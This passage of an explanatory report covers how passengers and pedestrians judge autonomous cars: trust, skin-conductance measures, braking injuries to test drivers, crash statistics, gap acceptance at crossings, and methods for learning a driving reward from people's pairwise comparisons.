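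Two passengers said that the style they wanted would depend on the trip, with relaxed driving on holiday and faster driving when late for an appointment. The same person may therefore want the reward to give progress a weight of 1 on a holiday trip and 2 when running late. Some passengers also didn't understand why the vehicle had overtaken a truck. They might have needed an explanation more than a different trajectory.

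In interviews, some passengers could hardly separate safety from trust. One man said that if he trusted the car he felt safe, and that for him it was the same thing. Others did make a distinction. Ten talked about the role of the safety driver, and one woman said she would have been less comfortable without him. In fact, the safety driver was driving the whole time, so the passengers had formed opinions about the abilities of an automated system that did not exist. This suggests that a pleasant ride is weak evidence of good software.

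### Signals and actions

Researchers also measure passengers' reactions without asking for their opinions, often by recording skin conductance. Stress or excitement makes people sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better, and two electrodes on the hand can record the change within seconds. In the two studies that compared human drivers with automation, skin conductance was closely related to the trust ratings and tended to be lower when the human drove.

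This gives the researcher a continuous record, so a jump in the signal can be matched to a particular lane change. But the signal shows how aroused a person is, not whether the feeling is good or bad, since both fear and enjoyment of a fast bend can raise it. In *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies*, 38 volunteers rode in the same vehicle with a human driver and with the automation. Their brain activity indicated less positive feeling when the vehicle drove itself, but no difference in arousal. A study that measured only arousal could have missed that difference. Some researchers use brain and emotion signals to train a car, and they also have to work out what a signal means.

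Takeovers are also evidence, since a supervising driver who grabs the wheel or brakes has shown some dissatisfaction with what the car was doing or about to do. In one trial of driver assistance, drivers overruled the lane-centring system about three times a minute and kept their feet on or above the pedals for 66% of the time while the car controlled its speed. They still rated their trust in the automation at 65%, so drivers can intervene often and trust the system a fair amount. A driver may take over out of fear, impatience or habit, or because supervising the car is their job. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take over at all, however bad the driving is.

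Falling asleep in a driverless car seems like the opposite of taking over. A passenger who does so presumably trusts the car to some degree or is very tired, but neither makes it less likely to crash. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* notes that the companies don't publish figures on such incidents, though officials in Austin said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025.

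### When braking causes injuries

Discomfort is most plainly physical when a car brakes harshly. TechCrunch examined US workplace-safety records and found that test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox had suffered injuries from their own cars' driving. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at at least 24 reported injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Gizmodo lists sprains, back pain and whiplash. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One of these drivers, in Phoenix, could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

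These numbers don't give a rate of injury, because they don't include the miles driven. Gizmodo reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles. Test drivers also spend far longer in the cars than passengers do, and the test cars were not necessarily the models that carry the public. SlashGear points out that Zoox's reports to the workplace regulator cover only its employees, so it is difficult to know how often passengers experience the same braking.

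The reports describe hard stops with two very different causes. In one case, a Waymo car braked for children in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. In others, Zoox cars braked hard because the system had wrongly detected something on the road. A feature such as hardest braking can have the same value in both kinds of case, and the person inside is hurt either way. But the Waymo stop may have saved a child, so a reward that prevented all such braking would be worse. The Zoox injuries resulted from detection errors. Braking would have been right if the obstacles had been real, so these injuries do not show that the reward puts too little weight on gentle braking.

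Unnecessary braking is dangerous as well as unpleasant. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after two Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind, reportedly injuring two people. Zoox recalled its vehicles in 2025 and says it fixed the defect, but SlashGear reports that Zoox test drivers were still complaining of hard braking in July 2026.

### Why a ride says little about crashes

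A passenger can judge comfort within minutes. A few hard stops are enough to show that a car brakes too hard. In the Leeds simulator, each person gave 24 ratings during a 15-minute drive. Crash risk is harder to judge from a ride, because crashes are so rare that almost every ride has none, even if the car is more dangerous than a human driver.

Statistics puts a number on how little a crash-free ride proves. Suppose that a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, with the same risk on every mile. The chance of driving m miles without a crash is then e^(−rm). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

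e^(−rm) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / m ≈ 3 / m

After 500 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 3/500, or one crash per 167 miles. A car that crashed that often would be dangerous, yet one passenger in twenty would ride 500 miles in it without a crash. After a single crash-free ride on the seven-kilometre route in Delft, the bound is about one crash every mile and a half.

Real crash rates are much lower, so they are even harder to tell apart from inside a car. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers do by Tesla's own figures. At that rate, a passenger has a 99.1% chance of riding 500 miles without a crash. In a fleet that crashed a quarter as often, the chance would be 99.8%. If a passenger starts out thinking they are equally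 likely to be in either fleet, 500 miles without a crash should raise their probability of being in the safer one from 50% to about 50.2%.

Even a whole fleet may drive too few miles to give a precise crash rate. Electrek's estimate is based on about 800,000 miles, which implies about 14 crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

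Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives Waymo's estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. By then, the cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, over 200,000 times the distance of the 500-mile passenger.

Comparisons of this kind also depend on what counts as a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, describes how researchers filtered crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. Then they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. A small bump can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors,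 so a count based on repair costs would make these cars look worse than they are. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) still doubts that the available data settle the question.

Passengers have information that no crash record contains, such as which of two low-risk ways to pass a truck frightens them. But their ratings can't show how much weight the reward should give to crashes. If one way of passing causes a crash once in a million attempts and another once in four million, passengers will almost never notice the difference in risk. A reward learned only from their ratings could therefore favour the more dangerous way because it is slightly smoother.

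## How pedestrians judge an approaching autonomous car

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge an approaching car's speed, distance and braking by eye before deciding whether to cross. Researchers can study whether and when pedestrians cross as well as what they say, and the two often differ.

### Time gaps and safety margins

The time gap is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian's path at its current speed. A car 40 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) leaves a gap of 4 seconds. Gap acceptance is the pedestrian's decision to cross in that time. Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, cite research on conventional vehicles in which the average accepted gap was between 3 and 7 seconds.

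Whether a gap is long enough depends on who is crossing. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, define the safety margin as the time between the pedestrian's finishing the crossing and the next vehicle's arrival. If the gap opens when one car has just passed, then

safety margin = time gap − delay before stepping off − time spent crossing

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. If they hesitate for half a second at the start of a 4-second gap, they clear the lane 1 second before the car arrives. Someone walking half as fast would still be in the lane when the car arrived.

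People can't see a time gap directly. According to Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, pedestrians can roughly estimate when a car will arrive, but they decide mainly by its distance, and they judge distance and speed less well when the car is faster. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which 60 people accepted shorter time gaps when the cars came faster. The main reason seems to be looming, the growth of the car's image as it approaches. A car of width w, at distance d and speed v, fills an angle of about w/d, which grows at the rate

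wv/d² = w/(vT²)

where T is the time gap, d/v. For the same time gap, a faster car is farther away and its image grows more slowly. With a gap of 4 seconds, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by 0.58 degrees per second at 25 mph but only 0.41 at 35 mph. The faster car looks less urgent, although it would arrive at the same moment and hit harder.

### Two ways to stop at the same point

The time gap is how long the car would take to arrive if it kept its speed, but the pedestrian also wants to know whether it will stop. Suppose two cars approach at 30 km/h and both stop 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian's path. One starts to brake 32.5 metres from the path and the other 12.5 metres from it. Stopping from speed v within a distance s takes a steady deceleration of v²/(2s), which is 1.2 m/s² for the early car and 3.5 m/s² for the late one. The table shows both cars from the moment they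 are 32.5 metres from the path, and each arrival time is calculated as if the car kept the speed it has at that moment.

| Seconds | Early car | Would arrive in | Late car | Would arrive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 km/h at 32.5 m | 3.9 s | 30 km/h at 32.5 m | 3.9 s |
| 1.2 | 25 km/h at 23.3 m | 3.4 s | 30 km/h at 22.5 m | 2.7 s |
| 2.4 | 20 km/h at 15.8 m | 2.9 s | 30 km/h at 12.5 m | 1.5 s |
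| 3.6 | 15 km/h at 10.0 m | 2.4 s | 15 km/h at 5.0 m | 1.2 s |
| 4.8 | 10 km/h at 5.8 m | 2.1 s | Stopped at 2.5 m | – |
| 7.2 | Stopped at 2.5 m | – | Stopped at 2.5 m | – |

At 2.4 seconds, the late car has shown no sign of stopping. It would arrive in 1.5 seconds, and the pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to cross, so waiting is sensible. The early car has already lost a third of its speed by then. A pedestrian who steps off in front of it will be across at 4.9 seconds, with the car still more than 5 metres away. Even if the car stopped braking as the pedestrian stepped off, the pedestrian would finish crossing about a third of a second before it arrived.

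Early gentle braking can be quicker for both the pedestrian and the passenger, as long as the pedestrian recognises it. The early car could then drive on after 4.9 seconds without having stopped. If the pedestrian waits for the late car to stop, the crossing ends after 7.3 seconds, and the car then has to pull away from a standstill. The early car takes 2.4 seconds longer to stop. A pedestrian who doesn't trust it and waits for it to stop will therefore finish crossing only after 9.7 seconds, and both people will lose time compared with late braking.

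It isn't easy for pedestrians to tell whether a car is yielding, because a car that slows down may be giving way or only approaching a junction. The University of Leeds' *Making self-driving cars human-friendly* describes research that models a pedestrian's decision to cross as drift diffusion, a model from neuroscience in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. In Innovations Report's copy of the release, a researcher says that pedestrians are often quite uncertain whether a car is yielding and wait until it has almost stopped. A planner could use such a model to choose braking that resolves the uncertainty sooner.

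### What people did and said in virtual reality

Nuñez Velasco and colleagues ran their own experiment in Leeds, in which 20 people aged 18 to 33 stood at the edge of a one-lane street in virtual reality. Two cars approached at 30 km/h, either 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt safe. In half the trials, the second car braked from 32.5 metres away and stopped, like the early car in the table. The second car had an attentive driver, a driver looking at his phone or nobody inside. Most participants completed 108 trials.

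Everyone crossed when the car yielded, some before it had stopped and some after, so the researchers analysed the decision to cross only in trials where the car didn't yield. In those trials, the odds of crossing in the short gap were 0.08 times the odds in the long one, so someone who took the long gap 80% of the time would take the short one about 24% of the time. Whether the car had a driver, and whether he was paying attention, made no significant difference to the decision.

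But it made a large difference to how safe people said crossing was. Shown pictures of the three cars afterwards, participants rated the safety of crossing in front of the attentive driver at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the empty car and 3.0 for the distracted driver. A designer who relied on these ratings would worry far more about the missing driver than one who relied on the crossings. The participants may also have decided whether to cross before they could see who was driving. On average they could make out a driver only within 34 metres, even with the cars' windows removed, and the second car was still 46 metres away when the longer gap opened.

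When the car yielded, pedestrians set off about three seconds later in the short gap than in the long one. In the long gap, they were willing to cross whether or not the car was slowing. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues conclude that in the short gap most people waited for the car to stop completely. But steady braking from that distance takes about seven seconds, so the average start time probably combines people who went at once with people who waited until the car had almost stopped.

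Twelve of the 20 participants thought the cars were automated. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues write that these participants crossed more often, but the reported odds ratio is 0.58, which means they crossed less often. The other odds ratios agree with the text, so the sentence saying they crossed more often is probably a mistake. The same twelve also started later and took longer to cross, so their safety margins were smaller. With only twelve people in one group and eight in the other, these differences could come from a few slow walkers.

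### Why the findings on trust differ

Participants in Leeds who trusted automated vehicles more were not significantly more likely to cross. The odds ratio was 1.10 per point of trust on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.27, p = .23). At the top of that interval, a person three points more trusting than another would have about twice the odds of crossing. The experiment had 20 participants, too few to show whether trust has a substantial effect.

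Feng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the social-technological intersection*, found a strong effect of trust. In their online survey, 589 people in China each watched three videos of a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights. The vehicle was 20, 35 or 50 metres away and travelling at 20, 30 or 40 km/h, and a text said whether it was autonomous. Participants chose not to cross in 74% of the 1,767 responses, to cross quickly in 18% and to cross normally in 8%.

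Their statistical model gives each answer a score, and people are more likely to choose answers with higher scores. Relative to crossing quickly, the score for not crossing rises by 0.031 for each extra km/h of the car's speed and falls by 0.071 for each extra metre of distance. If a car is going 10 km/h faster, it therefore needs to be only 4.4 metres farther away for people to be equally willing to cross. A car 35 metres away at 30 km/h would arrive in 4.2 seconds, but one 39.4 metres away at 40 km/h would arrive in 3.5. People partly allowed for speed, but not enough to keep the same time to cross, which fits the evidence that they judge mainly by distance.

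Trust had a much larger effect. One unit of trust, roughly a point on a seven-point scale, lowered the score for not crossing by 2.49, as much as another 35 metres of distance would. Trust in autonomous vehicles seems unlikely to have that large an effect by itself. The model applies the same effect to human-driven cars, where such trust should hardly matter, and it estimates trust partly from the crossing choices. Some of the estimated trust could therefore be a general readiness to cross. Trust also made people more likely to cross quickly rather than at a normal pace, although someone who expects a car to stop has no reason to hurry.

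Ye and colleagues asked 603 people, most of them male and under 35, to watch a virtual convoy of nine automated trucks at 20 km/h. The gaps between the trucks grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button at the last moment when they felt safe to cross. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds. Trust in the trucks had no significant direct effect on the accepted gap (−0.02), but more trusting people perceived less risk (−0.17), and people who perceived less risk accepted shorter gaps (0.49). Multiplying the last two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about −0.08 standard deviations. Accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 seconds, so a person one standard deviation more trusting accepted a gap about 0.12 seconds shorter through this indirect effect. Participants answered the questions about risk after choosing a gap, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit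 the choice.

This indirect route may explain part of the disagreement. The analysis of the Leeds experiment also included perceived risk and people's confidence in their ability to cross, so it would miss any effect of trust that works through either. But Feng and colleagues included perceived risk too and still found a large effect of trust, so there must be other reasons for the disagreement.

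A likelier explanation is that the studies differed in whether people expected the vehicle to yield. Feng and colleagues included a pedestrian crossing in their scene. Ye and colleagues left the crossing unmarked because their trucks never slowed down, and in China a truck must yield to someone about to use a marked one. The Leeds analysis covers only cars that didn't yield. Trust that a vehicle will stop is useful when it ought to stop and hasn't yet shown whether it will, but not when someone has to fit between two trucks that keep a constant speed.

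The participants' tasks also differed. People who walked across a virtual street had to act on their judgement, while those who answered a survey did not. Ye and colleagues summarise a real-world test by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, in which the trust of 24 people was unrelated to the gaps they accepted. In an earlier Delft experiment with 55 people, those who recognised a vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross in front of it. All these studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. An experiment that varied only the road markings would be more informative than another survey.

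### Cars with no visible driver

A virtual car can't hurt anyone, so researchers have also tried to find out what people do on real streets. In *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat and drove like an autonomous system. Sixty-seven people encountered the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. *Ghost driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015), an earlier presentation of the method, reported that it had convinced more than 80% of participants that the car had no driver.

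Nuñez Velasco and colleagues cite this study and the one by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues as evidence that pedestrians cross in the same way whether or not they can see a driver. Yet most of the people in Rodríguez Palmeiro's study said they had acted differently from normal. They may have misremembered, or the change may have been in something the researchers didn't measure, such as how long they looked at the car. In another field study with a hidden driver, *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), some pedestrians still gestured at the car, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross.

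### Signalling by motion and by display

A display on the outside of a car could help pedestrians who are unsure whether it is yielding. Ye and colleagues summarise several tests of such displays. In a virtual reality study by Bindschädel and colleagues, 51 participants crossed earlier and felt safer in front of automated vehicles with displays. But when only some of the vehicles had displays, participants became more cautious with the others. If one manufacturer adds displays, pedestrians may therefore take longer to cross in front of other manufacturers' cars. Deb and colleagues found that their 24 participants preferred the word "walk" and a spoken message that it was safe to cross.

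A message inviting pedestrians to cross can mislead them, because it applies only to the car that gives it. Dommes and colleagues had 60 people cross a virtual two-way street with automated cars in the near lane and conventional cars in the far one. When the automated cars gave way, people accepted shorter gaps in front of the conventional cars. The only signal was a car giving way, and people understood it correctly, but it still drew them into the path of other cars. An explicit invitation to walk could make this worse.

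A car's motion is a more basic signal to pedestrians than its display. Dey and colleagues showed 50 people videos of cars with hidden drivers and found that the decision to cross depended mainly on whether the car yielded, while automation made no significant difference. Every car gives this signal, even without a display, and a display that contradicts the braking will soon lose people's trust. Motion also matters more for a driving reward, because the trajectory includes when and how hard the car brakes, but not what it displays. A reward that scores only the hardest braking will favour the car in the table that brakes early, but only because gentler braking is better for the passenger. To account for what the pedestrian sees, the reward needs a feature such as how soon someone at the kerb can notice the car slowing.

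### Robotaxis at real crossings

In the experiments, a script or a hidden driver made the cars yield, but on the street they may not. In *The Washington Post*, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler described stepping onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and watching Waymo's robotaxis drive past. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen that failed to stop in one week. The count doesn't include the cars that did stop, and it can't show whether human drivers did better there. But crash statistics leave out this kind of failure. Waymo's cars can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still sometimes make pedestrians who have priority give way.

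People's views of these cars also depend on factors unrelated to the driving. In *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, researchers interviewed 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's autonomous cars. Those with a favourable view of technology or of the company's brand tended to trust the cars more. Trajectory features don't measure these attitudes, so pedestrians' trust ratings pose the same problem for a learned reward as passengers' ratings do.

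Newer studies focus on people who have encountered real robotaxis. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people meet commercial robotaxis on foot at urban intersections without signals, to track how their trust and behaviour changed. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, of whom 376 had ridden in a robotaxi and 435 had encountered one only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Such a sample lets researchers compare how riders and other road users see the safety of the same fleet.

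### Whose time counts

The passenger usually wants to get on and the pedestrian wants to cross. A reward learned only from passengers might, for example, give progress a weight of 1 and hardest braking a weight of −0.5. Driving on past a waiting pedestrian scores 1.0 for progress and 0 for braking, a total of 1.0. Yielding scores 0.6 for progress and 0.2 for braking, a total of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the car drives on. If the reward also had a feature for making a pedestrian wait, with a value of 1 if the car drives on and 0 if it yields, the car would yield once the penalty for this feature exceeded 0.5. The choices of passengers who care about pedestrians might reveal such a penalty, but it would measure how much the passengers mind the pedestrian having to wait, and the pedestrian may mind much more.

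Findings about how pedestrians decide when to cross may not be used for their benefit. Fewer than 1% of the participants in the truck experiment accepted a gap of 2 seconds. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend that convoys on main roads keep their gaps short enough to stop people from cutting in, and that cities build overpasses and underpasses where many people walk. There is a safety case for this, because frequent hard braking by heavy trucks is dangerous, but pedestrians would have to wait for the whole convoy to pass or walk to a footbridge.

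Some planners put the pedestrian into the objective. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic*, describe a controller that repeatedly chooses the acceleration with the lowest total cost over a short horizon. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. One part penalizes strong acceleration and braking, for the passenger's comfort, and another keeps the car near its intended speed. The third is for safety:

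safety cost = w / (x² + y²)

Here x and y are the distances of the car and the pedestrian from the point where their paths cross, and w is a weight. When the pedestrian is 2 metres from that point, the cost is 3.6 times as high with the car 5 metres away as with the car 10 metres away.

The controller also predicts what the pedestrian will do. It takes the time the car needs to reach the crossing point, subtracts the time the pedestrian needs and calls the difference T. It then predicts that the pedestrian will walk at a normal speed multiplied by

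1 / (1 + e^(c − T))

where c stands for the person's caution. If c is 3, a difference of 5 seconds gives 0.88, so the controller expects the person to cross at nearly full speed. A difference of 1 second gives 0.12, which amounts to waiting. Since the car's own braking changes T, the controller can take into account that slowing down will encourage the pedestrian to go.

Until the pedestrian enters the crossing zone, the controller multiplies the safety weight by a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the person's intention to cross. If the person stands still, this number shrinks over time so the car doesn't wait for ever. The minimum distance the car must keep shrinks in the same proportion. This saves time when the car estimates the person's intention correctly, but if it wrongly concludes that someone is waiting, it gives them less room just before they step out.

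Varga and colleagues tested the predictive controller with about 25 people, who walked in front of a projected street and signalled their intention with a joystick. The researchers compared the controller with a simpler set of rules that also used the joystick signal, and with a cautious car that ignored the signal and stopped whenever it got close to someone near the road. Participants either crossed first or let the car go first, and in some trials they hesitated before doing so. When they hesitated and then let the car pass, the encounter took 29.7 seconds on average with the cautious car, 17.2 with the predictive controller and 16.1 with the simple rules.

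Only 5 of the 24 participants preferred the car that always stopped, though one said it felt the safest. Fourteen preferred the car that followed simple rules, and 5 preferred the one with the predictive controller. So a car that always yields may please neither the passenger nor the pedestrian. The tasks probably made it look worse than it would on a busy street, because in half of them the participant was supposed to let the car go first, and a car that stops anyway is then a nuisance. People who want to cross might value it more, but they might also learn to exploit it by stepping out whenever they liked, which would be worse for the passenger.

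The researchers measured safety margins by time to collision, which averaged about 42 seconds for the cautious car and about 8 for the other two. Much of this difference reflects how long the cautious car stood still, because the measure divides distance by speed and treats a stationary car as moving at 0.05 metres per second. A car standing 3 metres away therefore counts as a minute from a collision. The experiment also had no passengers. Experts tuned the controller's weights by trial and error, so passengers' preferences were represented only by the experts' estimate of what a passenger would accept.

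## Learning a driving reward from comparisons

A computer can learn the weights from a person's comparisons, so experts don't have to guess them as they did for Varga's controller. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this that much later work builds on. Sadigh's thesis describes the method in full. Each time, the person compares two short drives that start in the same traffic scene. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of the weights and chooses the next pair to show.

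### From an answer to the weights

The reward is the weighted sum from the truck example. For a trajectory ξ with features Φ₁ to Φₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

If people always picked the trajectory with the higher reward, each answer would rule out every set of weights that ranks the pair the other way. But people make mistakes, so the method gives each answer a probability. The chance that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

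P(A) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here β is the rationality coefficient. When it is 0, people choose at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they pick the option with the higher reward. The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it is one half when they are equal. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights, so we can't use the answers to estimate β and the scale of the weights separately. Sadigh leaves β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, and limits the overall size of the weights instead.

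In the truck example, following scores 0.35 and overtaking scores 0.25 under the weights (1, −1, −0.5). With a β of 5, the chance that a person with these weights prefers following is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. Under the weights (2, −1, −0.5), following scores 0.95 and overtaking scores 1.25, so the chance falls to 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)), or 0.18.

Bayes' rule turns these chances into a conclusion about the weights. The computer multiplies the probability it gave each set of weights by the chance of the observed answer under those weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

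new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer | w)

Suppose the two sets of weights start out equally likely and the person prefers following. The probability of the first set then rises from 0.5 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18), or about 0.77. If the person had preferred overtaking, it would have dropped to 0.32, so either answer would leave both sets plausible.

A real program works with a continuous range of weights, so it can't calculate a probability for each one. Instead, it draws a sample of weights by a random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher. The method then uses this sample to represent everything learned from the answers so far.

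### Choosing the next question

Some pairs of trajectories reveal more than others. If one drive is faster, smoother and keeps farther from other cars, nearly everyone will prefer it, whatever their weights. Sadigh and colleagues therefore choose each pair by how much "volume" the answer is likely to remove. Volume means the total probability before rescaling. If the person picks A, the amount removed is the average of 1 − P(A | w) over the sampled weights. The computer can't know the answer in advance, so it looks for the pair with the largest value of

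min( average of 1 − P(A | w), average of 1 − P(B | w) )

For the truck question, the average chance of "following" is 0.40. The answer "following" would remove 0.60 of the volume and the other answer would remove 0.40. The question's score is the smaller of these amounts, 0.40. The highest possible score is 0.50, which occurs when both answers are equally likely under the computer's sample. The thesis shows that maximizing the smaller amount removed picks the same question as maximizing the expected amount removed.

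The computer builds the question from scratch. It adjusts the starting positions, the other car's movements and the two candidate drives until the score stops improving, while keeping every drive physically possible for the car. This can produce situations that rarely appear in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

Sadigh tested the method in a simulator with two cars and five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. A simulated user with known weights answered the comparisons, so the learned weights could be checked against the true ones. The test measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, averaged over the sample. Alignment starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the two sets differ only in scale.

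The tests compared the full method with two other ways of asking questions. One drew a traffic scene at random, drew two sets of weights from the current sample and showed the best drive for each. The other searched a fixed collection of questions for the one that removed the most volume. The full method did better than both (t = 122.4 and t = 35.4, each with p < .0001), and after 200 questions its weights were close to the true ones. These results show that choosing and building questions helps, but they don't measure how many questions it saves. If many of the 2,000 paired measurements in the tests came from successive questions in the same run, they weren't independent and the t-values are too high.

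Building questions from scratch has an advantage only when the computer must find real drives to compare. In a further test, the computer could pick any difference in features without finding two trajectories that produced it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but building them from scratch was no better than searching a fixed collection.

High alignment also doesn't guarantee the right driving. The weights (1, −1, −0.5) and (2, −1, −0.5) have an alignment of 0.95, yet the car stays behind the truck with one and overtakes with the other.

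### Questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that volume removal gives its top score to a question whose two trajectories are identical. Each answer then has a probability of one half under any weights, so the question scores 0.50, the maximum, even though the person's answer gives no information about what they want.

Near-identical pairs cause the same trouble in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the possibilities in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect judge could answer, but a person can't see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal had worked well only because the computer's search usually got stuck before it found the useless questions that score highest.

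Sadigh's guarantee for volume removal doesn't ensure that the questions are informative, because a series of identical pairs also removes a lot of volume. Under the guarantee, choosing one question at a time removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided that it uses about three times as many questions as that strategy and the computer's approximations cause no errors.

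The flaw depends on the exact choice formula. To speed up the sampling, Sadigh replaces the chance of an answer with a simpler function that equals 1 whenever the chosen trajectory has at least as high a reward as the other. If the computer also scored questions with that function, a question comparing two identical trajectories would remove no volume and rank last.

Bıyık and colleagues score questions by information gain instead:

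information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term is high when the computer can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the weights were known, and it lowers the question's score. The best question is therefore one whose answer the computer can't predict but the person can give easily.

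The table compares three questions for the two sets of weights in the truck example. In the version with a very slow truck, overtaking scores 1.0 for progress, 1.0 for closeness and 0.7 for hardest braking, while following scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. For the identical pair, the table gives the chances of picking the first trajectory.

| Question | Chance of "following" if progress has weight 1 | Chance if it has weight 2 | Volume score | Information gain |
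|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original truck | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.15 bits |
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Very slow truck | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

Volume removal does not distinguish the useless question from the best one. Information gain ranks the question about the very slow truck first, because people with either set of weights would find that choice fairly easy, and the two groups would usually give different answers.

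Fifteen people tried both methods in simulations that included driving. Each answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < .005), and in the driving task they could tell more of those pairs apart (p < .05). They also preferred the driving that resulted from their answers to those questions (p < .05). The researchers had first asked them to rank the features by importance so that their answers would be more consistent. Passengers who haven't thought about the features beforehand may be less consistent.

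Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", which is informative too. Their version of the formula allows for people failing to notice a small difference in reward. With the setting used in their simulations, a person would answer "about equal" to the original truck question 44% of the time if progress has a weight of 1, and 30% of the time if it has a weight of 2. That answer would raise the probability of the set of weights with progress at 1 from 0.50 to 0.59.

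Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, based on, for example, the time it takes, and the questions end when none would meet its minimum. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, the very slow truck would be worth asking about but the original truck wouldn't.

### Asking in batches

In the driving simulation from *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), the original method took 79.2 seconds to work out each question, so a person who answers 70 questions would spend about an hour and a half waiting.

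They solved this by choosing ten questions at a time and updating the weights only after all ten answers. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so a good batch also needs variety. The most successful of their four selection methods starts with 200 high-scoring questions and repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain. This cut the time to 5.5 seconds per question, or about six and a half minutes for 70. Part of the speedup came from selecting among 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, whereas the original method built each question from scratch.

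Choosing questions in batches uses the answers less efficiently, because the tenth question in a batch can't take account of the answers to the first nine. In a simple test system, the one-at-a-time method needed fewer questions than any of the batch methods. In two of the other simulated tasks it did poorly, perhaps because its search got stuck.

Ten people then answered 150 questions each about simulated driving. Bıyık and Sadigh observed that 70 answers were enough for "safe and sensible driving". However, the car's speed was fixed, and the computer controlled only the steering. The participants' weights were also very similar, since most people want a car to stay on the road and not hit anything. The result doesn't show how many answers it takes to learn whether someone would rather pass a truck, which is probably harder to learn.

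Two of the ten had unusual views on collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other saw some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that this may reflect a more aggressive driving style. But the two judged the collisions as outside raters, so their answers are poor evidence of what they would accept as passengers.

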